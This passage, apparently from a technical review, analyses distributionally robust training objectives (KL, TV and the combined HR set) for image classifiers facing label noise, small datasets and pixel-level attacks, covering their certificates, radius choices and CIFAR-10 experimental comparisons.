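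Independent labelling mistakes fit the oblivious model, but an attacker who picks examples from a finished dataset is adaptive. For the reversed set, Bennouna and Van Parys prove only an asymptotic guarantee for a model fixed in advance. The HR set has a finite-sample guarantee that also covers the trained model.

### The certificate

The certificate needs a safety margin δ > 0. Suppose that at most a share α − δ of the training examples is corrupt, and that every test-time change stays within N even after any further change of size δ. Bennouna and colleagues prove that the HR objective is at least the test loss for all θ at once, with probability at least

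1 − (4/δ)^(m(δ)) e^(−rn)

where m(δ) is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the set of possible examples. The number of weights in the network does not appear. For images, however, m(δ) is so large that the bound is useless at realistic sample sizes.

When the data are continuous, the divergence between the training examples and P is infinite. The margin avoids this by spreading the training examples out slightly before comparing them with P, much as in the smoothed divergence of Liu and colleagues. N must therefore include small changes in every direction of the image space, even if nobody will alter the images.

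Without those changes, combining the KL and TV balls is not enough. The network that memorises coin-flip labels has a true error rate of 50%, but with α = r = 0.1 its HR objective is about 28% at every sample size. If N includes small changes, this counterexample disappears once the sample is large enough, because training images with opposite labels then lie so close together that no network can fit both labels throughout their neighbourhoods.

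Bennouna and colleagues also prove that the HR objective is the lowest estimate with this guarantee, provided that α and r are positive and the loss is continuous and bounded. The proof follows the one for the KL objective, with an adversary added. If another estimate is lower for one model and one training set, the HR worst case gives a true distribution on which that estimate fails. An adversary can turn a sample from this distribution into that training set by replacing fewer than αn examples, with a probability that falls more slowly than e^(−rn).

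### Training with the HR objective

Bennouna and colleagues train a network by repeating these steps for each minibatch:

1. For each image, search N for the change that raises the loss most. The search moves the pixels in the direction of increasing loss and brings them back whenever they leave N. If N allows no changes, skip this step.
2. Compute the losses on the altered images and use the largest as a substitute for L.
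3. Find the worst-case weights. Up to a share α of the weight moves from the batch's examples to the substitute for L, and all the weights may then change within KL divergence r.
4. Hold these weights fixed, average the examples' gradients with them, and update θ. By Danskin's theorem, this average is the gradient of the objective when the worst case is unique.

Step 3 is a convex problem that standard solvers handle. A faster method is to sort the losses, replace the lowest fraction α of them with the largest loss, and search over the single number ν in the KL dual. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common image network, a pass through the training data took 2.75 minutes, compared with 2.60 for adversarial training and 0.24 for ERM, so nearly all the extra time over ERM is spent on the search in step 1.

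The procedure can underestimate the exact objective in three ways. The search may miss the worst change, the largest loss in the batch may be well below L, and the adversary cannot move weight between minibatches. In a batch of one example, reweighting has no effect because there is no other loss to move weight to. The average of the minibatch objectives never exceeds the full-dataset objective, because the average of the batches' worst cases also belongs to the full dataset's HR set. The certificate applies to the exact objective and does not automatically extend to the lower value that training computes.

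### Reweighting and transport with a single budget

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, analyse a set that reweights the training examples first and then moves them. Q belongs to the set if

min over Q′ of { KL(Q′‖P̂) + C(Q′, Q) } ≤ r

where C is the cost of transporting Q′ to Q. Other f-divergences can replace KL. The HR set limits corruption and sampling separately, whereas here one budget pays for both reweighting and movement. The direction of the KL divergence is also different, so Q contains only training examples and altered versions of them.

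The dual has the same form as the one for KL(Q‖P̂), but each loss ℓᵢ becomes

max over x̃ of { ℓ(θ; x̃, yᵢ) − λ c(xᵢ, x̃) }

where c(xᵢ, x̃) is the cost of changing image xᵢ into x̃. Training therefore looks for harmful changes that are cheap and gives more weight to the examples where they do most damage. The cost can be zero for changes up to a fixed size and rise gradually beyond it, which allows a larger change if it is especially effective.

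Birrell and Shen prove that the lowest robust loss on the sample approaches the lowest robust loss on the population. For transport without reweighting, the probability that the two differ by at least 2Dₙ + ε in a given direction is at most exp(−2nε²/β²), where β is the largest loss and Dₙ measures the complexity of the set of models. With β = 4, ε = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, this bound is about 4 in a million. However, Dₙ may be large for a neural network. With reweighting, the result also requires enough examples of every class, because the worst case may put nearly all its weight on one class.

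They regard this convergence as a stronger result than the upper bound of Liu and colleagues, since an upper bound may remain far too high however much data there is. However, convergence requires a limit on the complexity of the models, which the certificates for the smoothed and HR sets do not need.

Changing a label has infinite transport cost in this set, so transport cannot correct a wrong label. Reweighting can still reach the clean distribution when every image has the same noise rate η and r is at least ln(1/(1 − η)). But the convergence result is for the distribution that produced the training data, so if its labels are noisy, the trained model approaches the robust optimum for the noisy distribution.

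### Transport balls for continuous labels

For labels such as a person's age, the size of an error matters as well as whether there is one. If every recorded age is wrong by a few weeks, the total variation between the true and recorded data is 1, the same as if every age were wrong by decades. A transport ball instead limits the average size of the error. A radius of six months allows every age to be wrong by six months, or 5% of ages to be wrong by ten years.

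Guo, Wang and Yi (2026), in *Dual-Granularity Learning for Regression with Continuous Noisy Labels*, consider such a ball in a theoretical extension of their training method. Their model predicts the label as a linear function of features z with coefficients θ. With the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to τ and linear with slope τ beyond that, the worst case over a ball of radius ρ is

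average Huber loss + ρτ √(‖θ‖² + 1)

when the transport cost is the Euclidean distance between pairs (z, y). The 1 under the root comes from moving labels and ‖θ‖² from moving features. If only the labels could move, the penalty would be ρτ for every θ, so the robust model would be the same as the ordinary Huber model. Protection against label errors alone would raise the bound without changing what the model learns.

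Guo and colleagues prove their theorem for a related estimator, which adds the ridge penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the average loss instead of the exact penalty. With d features and N examples, the estimation error is at most a constant times √((d + s)/N) with probability at least 1 − 5e^(−s), if λ is small enough. The same bound holds with λ = 0, so the theorem gives no evidence that the penalty improves accuracy. The theorem also assumes that the label errors average zero, so it does not cover annotators who consistently underestimate people's ages.

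## What a radius means in numbers

Training with the KL or TV objective requires choosing a value for r or α. α is the largest share of training examples that may be wrong. The meaning of r is less obvious. One can treat it as a confidence level, as the size of a variance penalty, or as the rate at which the risk of failure falls, and these interpretations lead to very different values. Bennouna and colleagues trained networks with r between 0.05 and 0.2. These radii are far larger than a confidence interval requires and far too small for the finite-sample guarantee to be informative for images.

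### Confidence level, penalty and decay rate

The smallest sample in those experiments is 2,500 training images, or 5% of CIFAR-10's training set. At that size, Lam's radius for one fixed model, 3.84/(2n) = 1.92/n, is 0.00077. With this radius, the KL objective is approximately the upper end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval for the true risk, so it is below the true risk in about 2.5% of samples.

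A radius of r adds a penalty of about √(2r) standard deviations of the loss to the empirical risk. With 2,500 examples, the standard error of the average loss is 0.02 standard deviations. A radius of 0.00077 adds 0.039 standard deviations, or the familiar 1.96 standard errors. A radius of 0.05 adds 0.32 standard deviations, or about 16 standard errors.

| r | Penalty in standard deviations | Penalty in standard errors, n = 2,500 | Sample size for which 1.92/n equals r |
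|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00077 | 0.039 | 1.96 | 2,500 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 16 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 22 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 32 | 10 |

If the radius is set to give a confidence level for a fixed model, r = 0.05 would suit a dataset of 38 images. Training searches over many models, which justifies a larger radius, but Lam's method for calculating that radius does not cover networks that can fit any set of labels.

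When r is read as a decay rate, the probability of failure is at most a constant times e^(−rn). With r = 0.05 and n = 2,500, the exponential is e^(−125), or about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵. This bound guarantees near certainty only if the constant is far smaller than e^125.

### The constant in the finite-sample guarantee

The certificate for the HR objective has the constant (4/δ)^m, where δ is the safety margin and m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the set of possible examples. For δ = 0.1, the bound on the failure probability is

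40^m × e^(−125)

Since ln 40 is 3.69, the bound is below one only if m is less than 125/3.69, or about 34. With 33 balls it is 3.8%, but with 34 it is above one and therefore uninformative.

Covering images takes far more than 34 balls. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. Two images in the same ball of radius 0.1 are at most 0.2 apart in Euclidean distance, so their colour values typically differ by less than one of the 256 brightness levels. Different photographs are almost never that similar, so nearly every training image needs its own ball, and m is at least about 2,500.

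Collecting more images does not help if each new one requires another ball. As long as m is at least n, the bound is below one only if r exceeds ln(4/δ), which is 3.7 for δ = 0.1. At that radius, a network with zero training loss has a KL objective equal to 97.5% of the largest possible loss. For the bound to be below one at r = 0.05, the dataset would need about 74 images per ball.

A larger margin would reduce the number of balls, but it would use up more of α. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the theorem allows no corrupted examples. The values of α in these experiments permit a δ of at most 0.2. Even then, ln(4/δ) is 3.0, 15 times the largest r that Bennouna and colleagues tried.

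When the bound is empty, the objective may still exceed the test loss, but we cannot use the theorem to determine which radius is large enough. The values from 0.05 to 0.2 are tuned settings, like the strength of weight decay, and a statement such as "r = 0.1 gives 99% confidence" would have no basis for an image classifier.

### From a noise rate to α

Papers on label noise often state a nominal rate. In the experiments of Bennouna and colleagues it equals the noise rate, because they always replace a label with a different one. Where the replacement is a random draw from all k classes, including the original one, the expected share of wrong labels is

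η = nominal rate × (k − 1)/k

With two classes, a nominal noise rate of 20% makes only 10% of the labels wrong. Setting α to the nominal rate is still safe in such an experiment, because there cannot be more wrong labels than replaced ones, but with two classes it allows for twice as many wrong labels as there are.

Real datasets have no nominal noise rate, but a second round of labelling can give an estimate. If experts check 500 randomly chosen examples and find 50 mislabelled, the estimated noise rate is 10%, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. An α of about 0.13 would cover most of the uncertainty.

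If α is too low, the objective may understate the clean loss. For the network that memorised its training labels, 10% of which were wrong, the TV objective with L = 4 equals the clean loss of 0.4 at α = 0.1 but is only 0.2 at α = 0.05. For each percentage point that α is too low, the objective can understate the clean loss by up to 0.01L.

Setting α too high loosens the bound and puts too much weight on the hardest example in training. For the ten training losses, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the TV objective from 0.72 to 1.11. When the largest loss in a minibatch of 128 images replaces L, the same change nearly doubles the weight of the image with that loss, to about 0.21, even if its label is wrong. Bennouna and colleagues found that too large an α makes the model overly conservative and worsens its test loss.

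### Radii applied to minibatches

The theory defines r and α for the whole training set, but neural networks train on minibatches, and the usual procedure finds a separate worst case within each batch. r should still stay the same. The variance of the losses within a random batch is on average almost the variance in the full dataset, so the same r gives nearly the same penalty. Recalculating r as 1.92/n with n set to a batch size of 128 would give 0.015, about 20 times the radius for 2,500 images, and would make the penalty 4.4 times as large.

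The two objectives can still differ considerably when high losses are rare. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of a large dataset wrong, the loss is 0–1, and the constraint is KL(P̂‖Q) ≤ 0.05. The objective on the full dataset is 7.8%. If the largest loss in each batch replaces L, the objective averages 6.2% over random batches of 128 and 2.2% over random batches of ten. About 90% of the batches of ten contain no errors, so their objective is zero.

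*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) bounds this shortfall for CVaR and the chi-squared divergence. With a fixed chi-squared radius, the shortfall is at most proportional to 1/√b for batches of size b, apart from a logarithmic factor. If training replaces the radius with a penalty of λ times the divergence, subtracted inside the maximum, the shortfall is at most proportional to 1/b. Quadrupling the batch size roughly halves the bound with a fixed radius and divides it by four with a fixed λ.

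In their experiments, the shortfall did little harm to training. They fitted linear classifiers to features from pretrained networks, on ImageNet and on a mixture of handwritten and typed digits. Training with almost any batch size above ten came close to the best value of the full objective, except with the fixed chi-squared radius on the digits. The batch objective was lower than the full one by about as much as the theory predicts, but the two had similar minimisers. Training on minibatches can therefore find a good model while giving a poor estimate of its worst-case loss. To get within 2% of the best value, training on the full dataset took 9 to 36 times as much computation as training with batches of 50 to 5,000.

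Later work removes the bias by changing the objective. For KL(Q‖P̂) with a fixed λ, the dual contains the logarithm of an average of exponentials, and averaging this logarithm over batches does not give the logarithm of the overall average. Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, replace KL with a modified divergence that caps each example's weight at a chosen multiple of its ordinary weight. Its dual is a plain average over examples, with one extra number to learn alongside θ, so a batch of any size gives an unbiased gradient.

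The cap also limits the influence of a wrong label. For the ten training losses with λ = 1, the mislabelled photograph has a weight of 0.41 under KL. It has a weight of 0.17 under the modified divergence when the cap is twice a photograph's ordinary weight.

Dropping the logarithm also makes the gradient unbiased, but each example's contribution is then multiplied by exp(ℓ/λ), which can be very large or very small. *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model* (2024) divides this factor by exp(τ/λ), where τ is a target loss, to keep the size of the gradients manageable.

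### Choosing radii on held-out data with wrong labels

The radius cannot be chosen by minimizing the training objective, which is always lowest at a radius of zero. Levy and colleagues note that one usually has no prior knowledge of the right radius and suggest tuning λ on validation data. Bennouna and colleagues tried the values 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for each of r, α and the size of the allowed pixel changes, and compared the 64 combinations using a 70/30 split of the training data. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) combines calibration with tuning by training a radius to follow a high quantile of past forecast errors and then adjusting it to improve the resulting decisions.

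If the held-out examples come from the same source as the training set, their labels are noisy too. Whether they still pick the right radius depends on the noise and on the measure of performance. With two classes and a label that flips with probability η(x), a classifier disagrees with the recorded label with probability η(x) where it is right and 1 − η(x) where it is wrong. Therefore

noisy error rate = average of η(x) + average of (1 − 2η(x)) over the images it gets wrong, counting the others as zero

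The first average is the same for every classifier. The noise matters only because each mistake counts with a weight of 1 − 2η(x).

If η is the same for every image and below one half, all mistakes have equal weight and the expected ranking is correct, but the comparison becomes less reliable. Suppose two classifiers have true error rates of 5% and 7%, and both are wrong on 1% of the images. On 1,000 clean validation images, the better one makes fewer errors about 97% of the time. With 20% of the labels flipped, the expected gap shrinks from 20 images to 12, and the better one has fewer measured errors about 88% of the time. Restoring the original reliability takes about 2,800 noisy images, so a small set of carefully checked labels can be more useful than a large noisy one. A search over 64 settings needs even more data, because a poor setting is more likely to score best by chance when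 there are more to compare.

Unequal noise can reverse the ranking even with unlimited validation data. Suppose dogs and cats are equally common, and 30% of dog labels and 10% of cat labels flip. A mistake on a dog then has weight 0.4 and a mistake on a cat has weight 0.8. The table compares two radii that lead to different mixes of dog and cat errors.

| Model | Error on dogs | Error on cats | True error rate | Noisy error rate |
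|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller radius | 8% | 2% | 5.0% | 22.4% |
| Larger radius | 3% | 6% | 4.5% | 23.0% |

Validation on noisy labels selects the smaller radius, although the larger one gives the better classifier. If the noise rate exceeds one half for some images, misclassifying them improves the validation score. This can happen when the same features mislead both annotators and models.

Under any noise with η(x) below one half, a classifier that makes only some of another's mistakes and no new ones has the lower noisy error rate, because every mistake has a positive weight. This comparison rarely applies to a change of radius, which usually removes some errors and adds others.

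Cross-entropy on noisy labels is a worse guide for tuning r or α than the error rate, because even symmetric noise can reverse its ranking of two equally accurate classifiers (see the background section). Tuning on this loss favours models whose confidence matches the noisy labels, and these models may have a higher loss on clean test data.

### Trading the mean against the variance

Validation usually selects the setting with the best average result. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, argue that this overlooks the main benefit of robustness, which is lower variance. They study objectives with a fixed λ and measure robustness by 1/λ. For small 1/λ, the variance of the loss on new data falls in proportion to 1/λ, while the bias that robustness introduces raises the mean loss only in proportion to 1/λ². This is because the mean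 loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move away from the best θ hardly changes it, while the variance usually has a nonzero slope there.

Robust training also changes the average loss by an amount proportional to 1/(λn), which may be positive or negative. A robust model therefore sometimes has a lower average loss than ERM, but in this theory the advantage is small and disappears as the dataset grows.

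To choose λ, they estimate both quantities with the bootstrap:

1. Draw n examples from the training data with replacement.
2. Train a robust model on this resample for each candidate λ.
3. Compute the mean and variance of each model's loss on the original data.
4. Repeat with new resamples and average the results for each λ, adding the variance of the mean loss between resamples.

Plotting the mean against the variance shows where further robustness starts to do more harm than good. In a logistic regression on 569 breast cancer cases, 1/λ = 0.2 gave the best mean log-likelihood, 1.1% better than ordinary maximum likelihood, and reduced the variance by 33%. Doubling 1/λ to 0.4 eliminated the gain in the mean but increased the variance reduction to almost 40%.

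In a second example, Gotoh and colleagues divided an investment among ten industry portfolios using 50 months of returns. Average utility was highest with no robustness, so ordinary validation would have chosen ERM. Setting 1/λ to 3 cut the variance by 42% and lowered expected utility by 0.07%. They judged values between 2 and 5 reasonable, whereas the usual 95% confidence set corresponded to 58. Portfolios that robust had low variance in later data, but substantially lower utility.

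Setting the radius from a confidence level gave too much robustness here, but for 2,500 images it gave a radius far below those used in training. The results differ because the two calculations use different confidence sets. Gotoh and colleagues tested the common rule that the ball should contain the true distribution, while Lam's radius covers only the average loss of one fixed decision. For 50 observations, Lam's radius is 0.038. A random resample of 50 distinct observations has an average KL divergence of about 0.57 from the original data, so a ball meant to contain most resamples needs a radius at least 15 times as large.

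The theory assumes a smooth, strictly convex loss and a large sample, so it does not cover neural networks. The bootstrap also takes a lot of computation for them, since 25 resamples and four values of λ mean training 100 networks. If the original labels are noisy, the estimated mean and variance include that noise.

The trade-off also depends on the loss having many possible values. Under the 0–1 loss, a model with error rate R has variance R(1 − R), so when error rates are below one half, the setting with the lowest mean loss also has the lowest variance. Someone who cares only about accuracy can therefore choose the radius by the error rate alone.

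## Experiments on subsampled and mislabelled images

Bennouna and colleagues presented the main experiments on training neural networks with the KL, TV and HR objectives at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. On CIFAR-10, the KL objective lowered the test loss when there were few training images, but it hardly changed the error rate in the settings where they measured it. When some labels were wrong, the TV objective lowered both the test loss and the error rate. Neither objective protected against small changes to the test images. Later work has repeated only one of the experiments, on overfitting in adversarial training, and found a smaller benefit from HR.

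### One error at a time

To test the KL objective, Bennouna and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on random subsets containing 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with labels and pixels unchanged. They compared ERM (r = 0) with radii of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, running ten trials on random subsets for each radius. A positive r lowered the average test loss, and by much more on the small subsets. A larger r also made the test loss vary less between subsets.

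To test the TV objective, they gave 5%, 10% or 25% of the training images a random wrong label and compared ERM (α = 0) with α = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, again with ten trials each. The TV objective lowered the test loss, and the reduction was largest with 25% wrong labels, even though the largest α was then below the noise rate and the TV bound guaranteed nothing about the clean loss. The improvement is somewhat surprising, because the procedure puts extra weight on the hardest example in each batch, which may well be mislabelled.

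Both experiments measured cross-entropy, which can fall while the error rate stays the same if a network becomes less confident in its mistakes. A small convolutional network gave similar results on MNIST, again only for the loss.

### Several errors at once

Bennouna and colleagues then compared error rates in five settings. Two used the full training set, with either clean or attacked test images. The other three used random 25% subsets with 10% of the training labels flipped at random, attacked test images, or both. No setting combined a small training set with correct labels and clean test images, so there is no error rate for the one problem the KL objective is designed to solve.

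The attacks changed each image by at most 0.1 in Euclidean distance, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, this is less than half a brightness level per value. Bennouna and colleagues kept the attacks this small because larger ones made training fail when the data also had the other errors.

The comparison includes four other defences. Adversarial training and TRADES both protect against attacked images, TRADES by penalising a network for changing its predictions when an image changes slightly. Deep partition aggregation (DPA) protects against wrong labels. It splits the data into parts, trains a network on each part and combines their predictions, so each wrong label affects only one network. The fourth defence trains DPA's networks adversarially.

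The table gives average error rates, with the worst of ten trials in brackets where Bennouna and colleagues report it. The first row gives the number of settings each method could choose from.

| Method | ERM | KL | TV | HR | Adversarial training | TRADES | DPA | DPA with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings tried | 1 | 4 | 4 | 64 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| Clean, full data | 9.4% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 9.0% | 10.6% | 13.9% | 15.6% | 18.6% |
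| Attacked, full data | 35.4% | 38.1% | 40.8% | 18.5% | 20.2% | 32.8% | 39.2% | 27.8% |
| 25% subset, 10% flipped | 28.8% (30.5%) | 28.4% (31.5%) | 25.3% (27.1%) | 25.3% (27.1%) | 30.1% (32.4%) | 32.6% (34.3%) | 35.4% (37.9%) | 37.0% (38.2%) |
| 25% subset, attacked | 43.9% (50.5%) | 43.9% (50.5%) | 43.9% (50.5%) | 33.0% (34.4%) | 33.8% (35.3%) | 43.3% (46.9%) | 50.3% (51.4%) | 47.1% (48.0%) |
| 25% subset, 10% flipped, attacked | 52.2% (55.5%) | 49.9% (54.7%) | 50.6% (54.4%) | 36.6% (38.9%) | 40.6% (41.7%) | 49.7% (52.0%) | 49.6% (51.4%) | 45.2% (46.1%) |

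The clearest result for the TV objective is with flipped labels and clean test images, where its error rate was 3.5 percentage points lower than ERM's. Its worst trial was better than ERM's average, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. HR had exactly the same average and worst trial as TV, probably because r and the size of the pixel changes were both set to zero during validation, which turns HR into TV. If so, protection against sampling error added nothing to protection against wrong labels, even though the networks were trained on only a quarter of the data.

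The KL objective was only 0.4 points better than ERM in that setting, and its worst trial was a point worse than ERM's worst trial. On clean, full data it was also 0.4 points better, a difference of 40 of the 10,000 test images. That gain might disappear against a stronger baseline. Bennouna and colleagues used no weight decay, and ERM's error rate of 9.4% is well above the roughly 5% that ResNet-18 reaches with well-tuned ordinary training.

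When the test images were attacked, KL and TV did worse than ERM on the full dataset and no better on the clean-label subsets. With subsampling, label noise and attacks combined, they were about two points better than ERM but still misclassified half the images. Neither objective accounts for small changes to every image, so there was no reason to expect either to protect against these attacks.

HR's advantage is most convincing when all three problems occur together. Its error rate was 4 points below that of adversarial training, the next best method, and even its worst trial beat adversarial training's average. HR includes adversarial training as a special case, so this gain presumably comes from adding r, α or both. With attacked images and correct labels, the gain was 1.7 points on the full dataset and 0.8 on the subsets.

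DPA did worse than ERM in four of the five settings. It split the data into at least five parts, so on a 25% subset each of its networks had at most 2,500 images. DPA may do much better with more data, so beating it here is weak evidence for HR.

### How the choice of settings affects the comparison

Bennouna and colleagues chose every method's settings by validation. HR's 64 combinations include every setting available to KL, TV and adversarial training, so with reliable validation HR could do worse than these methods only by chance. Its first place in every test is therefore partly a result of the experimental design.

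The larger search is useful in practice because users often do not know which errors their data contain. But it took 64 training runs, and the other methods could have been given the same number for tuning the learning rate or weight decay. Hanselle and colleagues avoid this imbalance in their 2026 comparison of robust methods by trying the same number of settings for each method and each combination of methods.

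Some of the scores are hard to explain if validation worked as intended. KL with r = 0 and TV with α = 0 are both ERM, so validation could have selected ERM for either method. It apparently did for the 25% subsets with attacked images, where ERM, KL and TV have the same average and the same worst trial. But on the full dataset with attacked images, KL was 2.7 points worse than ERM and TV was 5.4 points worse. Validation could also have selected ERM by allowing no pixel changes in adversarial training, yet adversarial training was 1.2 points worse than ERM on clean images.

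One possible reason is that validation for KL and TV used clean images even when the test images were attacked, though Bennouna and colleagues do not say which images they used. Chance may also have contributed, because the results of networks without adversarial training can vary greatly under attack. On the 25% subsets, ERM's worst trial under attack was 6.6 points above its average. Bennouna and colleagues do not give this information for the full dataset, so the ranking of ERM, TV and KL under attack is uncertain.

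The label noise was also the easiest kind to handle. Bennouna and colleagues describe the flips as poisoning, but they chose the labels at random rather than adversarially, without favouring any class or the more ambiguous images. If the validation labels contained the same noise, random flips would also have distorted the choice of α less than class-dependent errors can. The grid for α included 0.1, the noise rate in the comparison.

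### Overfitting in long training runs

Adversarial training has a problem called robust overfitting, in which the error rate on attacked test images falls, then rises as training continues. Bennouna and colleagues repeated a 2020 experiment by Rice, Wong and Kolter to see whether a positive r prevents this overfitting. They set α to zero and trained a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, with attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8/255, or eight brightness levels.

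The final adversarially trained network misclassified 53.9% of attacked test images, compared with 49.6% for HR and 52.0% for TRADES. HR's test loss fell throughout training, while adversarial training's test loss rose sharply in the later stages.

Adversarial training with early stopping had an error rate of 46.9%, while HR's never fell below 47.8% during training. Bennouna and colleagues object that early stopping may be unreliable in practice, because the error rate changes steeply around the best stopping point, especially on smaller datasets. In this experiment, however, early stopping came within 0.2 points of the lowest error rate in its run. HR still makes it safer to train for too long.

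Long training may also have exaggerated the benefits in the other experiments, in which Bennouna and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data. In a pilot study on CIFAR-10 with 25% label noise, Hanselle and colleagues compared ERM with Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Mixup's error rate on clean labels was 1.8 points lower than ERM's after 60 passes, 5.9 after 120 and 7.2 after 180, but only 1.9 points lower when they used validation data to choose the length of each run. Most of the advantage after 180 passes came from training ERM beyond its best point.

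The same may be true of part of TV's 3.5-point advantage over ERM, because wrong labels do more damage once a network has had time to memorise them. Stopping every method at the same early point would also be unfair, because the settings that ranked highest after 20 passes in the pilot study tended to rank lowest after 180. A fairer comparison would choose the training length separately for each method.

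### Later tests

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, reran the overfitting experiment with three random seeds to test their own competitor to HR. Their method adds KL reweighting to a form of adversarial training based on the Wasserstein distance. They also tried CIFAR-100 and a larger network, WideResNet-28-10. The table gives the final error rate on attacked test images, followed by the lowest rate during training.

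| Data and network | Adversarial training | HR | Wasserstein | Wasserstein with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 54.8% / 47.1% | 52.7% / 48.8% | 53.4% / 46.8% | 51.4% / 48.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 51.2% / 44.4% | 51.6% / 47.6% | 51.0% / 44.2% | 48.7% / 46.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.1% / 70.6% | 78.9% / 71.7% | 77.9% / 70.7% | 76.9% / 71.1% |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, HR again had a lower final error rate than adversarial training, but by 2.2 points instead of the 4.3 that Bennouna and colleagues found. With the larger network and on CIFAR-100, HR's final error rate was slightly higher than adversarial training's. On unaltered test images, HR's error rate was 0.9 points higher than adversarial training's with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points higher with the larger network.

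The methods in the last two columns differ only in KL reweighting. Reweighting lowered the final error rate by 1.0 to 2.3 points in all three tests, but it raised the lowest error rate reached during training by 0.4 to 2.0 points. The original experiment shows the same pattern, with HR having the lower final error rate and adversarial training the lower minimum. KL reweighting thus seems to limit the damage from training too long, but to make the network somewhat worse when training stops at the right time.

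HR's advantage also depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it was 2.4 points against a 200-step search for harmful changes, but only 0.4 points against AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. The 0.4-point advantage is about as large as the variation between seeds. Much of HR's apparent protection may therefore come from making harmful changes harder for one kind of search to find.

These tests used the full training sets and correct labels, so they did not measure learning from small or mislabelled datasets. In the closest later test of KL reweighting on unattacked images, Hanselle and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 40,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images with the version based on KL(Q‖P̂). The KL objective again improved the loss much more than the error rate. It lowered cross-entropy on validation images from 0.201 to 0.179, the lowest of the five individual methods they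 compared, but its error rate on test images with blur, noise and other corruptions was 24.7%, compared with 24.8% for ERM.

Hanselle and colleagues also found that only mild reweighting was worthwhile, because stronger reweighting increased validation loss on balance. They measured the strength of reweighting by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. The settings they kept for the KL objective preserved at least 90% of each batch's effective sample size, which corresponds to a KL divergence of at most about 0.05. Bennouna and colleagues used 0.05 as the smallest positive radius in their experiments.

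No published study from 2024 to 2026 appears to repeat the experiments on small subsets or flipped labels, or to test the TV or HR objective on labelling errors made by people. Evidence on larger images and networks is also missing. Bennouna and colleagues timed HR on Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes, but reported no error rates on that dataset.

Researchers have tested other objectives on datasets with real labelling errors. *Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) uses images labelled by human annotators to test an objective based on the worst case around estimates of the true labels. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* uses CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 with human labelling errors, and the web images of WebVision, but its objective lowers the weight of high-loss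 examples instead of raising it.

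## Whether a valid upper bound gives a better classifier

If a training objective is an upper bound on every model's true loss, it is tempting to conclude that minimising it gives a better model than ERM. Write B(θ) for the objective and R(θ) for the true risk. If the bound holds for every θ, then

R(θ_robust) ≤ B(θ_robust) ≤ B(θ_ERM)

The first step holds because the bound is valid, and the second because θ_robust minimises B. Neither step limits how low R(θ_ERM) can be, so the ERM model may still have the lower true risk. We could rule this out if B(θ_robust) were below R(θ_ERM), but we do not know R(θ_ERM), and the bounds are rarely that tight.

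A valid upper bound need not give a better classifier. For example, adding the largest possible loss L to the empirical risk gives a valid bound for every model, but because L is constant, minimising the sum is the same as ERM. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) treats the validity of a bound and the quality of the chosen solution as separate criteria.

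The KL and TV objectives can fail in the same way. Suppose classifier A gets 4 of 100 training photographs wrong and has a true error rate of 9%, while classifier B gets 6 wrong and has a true error rate of 7%. The table gives the worst-case error rates for r = 0.05 and α = 0.06.

| Classifier | Training error | KL(Q‖P̂) objective | KL(P̂‖Q) objective | TV objective | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
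| A | 4% | 11.5% | 13.3% | 10% | 9% |
| B | 6% | 14.8% | 16.4% | 12% | 7% |

All six bounds are valid, and all three objectives choose A, as ERM does. B is the better classifier.

### The worst case ranks classifiers by their training error

Under the 0–1 loss, this agreement with ERM is expected. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that the worst-case error rate over an f-divergence ball around the training distribution ranks classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error rate, as long as the worst case is below 1.

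A short proof for KL(Q‖P̂) ≤ r starts with a classifier that gets a share p of the training examples wrong. Take any Q in the ball, and let q be the error rate under Q. Now spread Q's weight evenly over the misclassified examples, and likewise over the correctly classified ones. The error rate stays at q, and the divergence cannot rise, because f is convex. The worst case is therefore the largest q that satisfies

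q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ r

For a fixed q above p, the left-hand side falls as p rises towards q, so a larger q is allowed. The worst-case error therefore rises with the training error until q reaches 1 at p = e^(−r). At r = 0.05, this happens only when a classifier gets more than 95% of its training examples wrong. The same argument works for KL(P̂‖Q), and the TV objective adds α to every error rate.

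The result also means that we choose the same regularisation strength whether we compare worst-case or ordinary error rates on the validation data.

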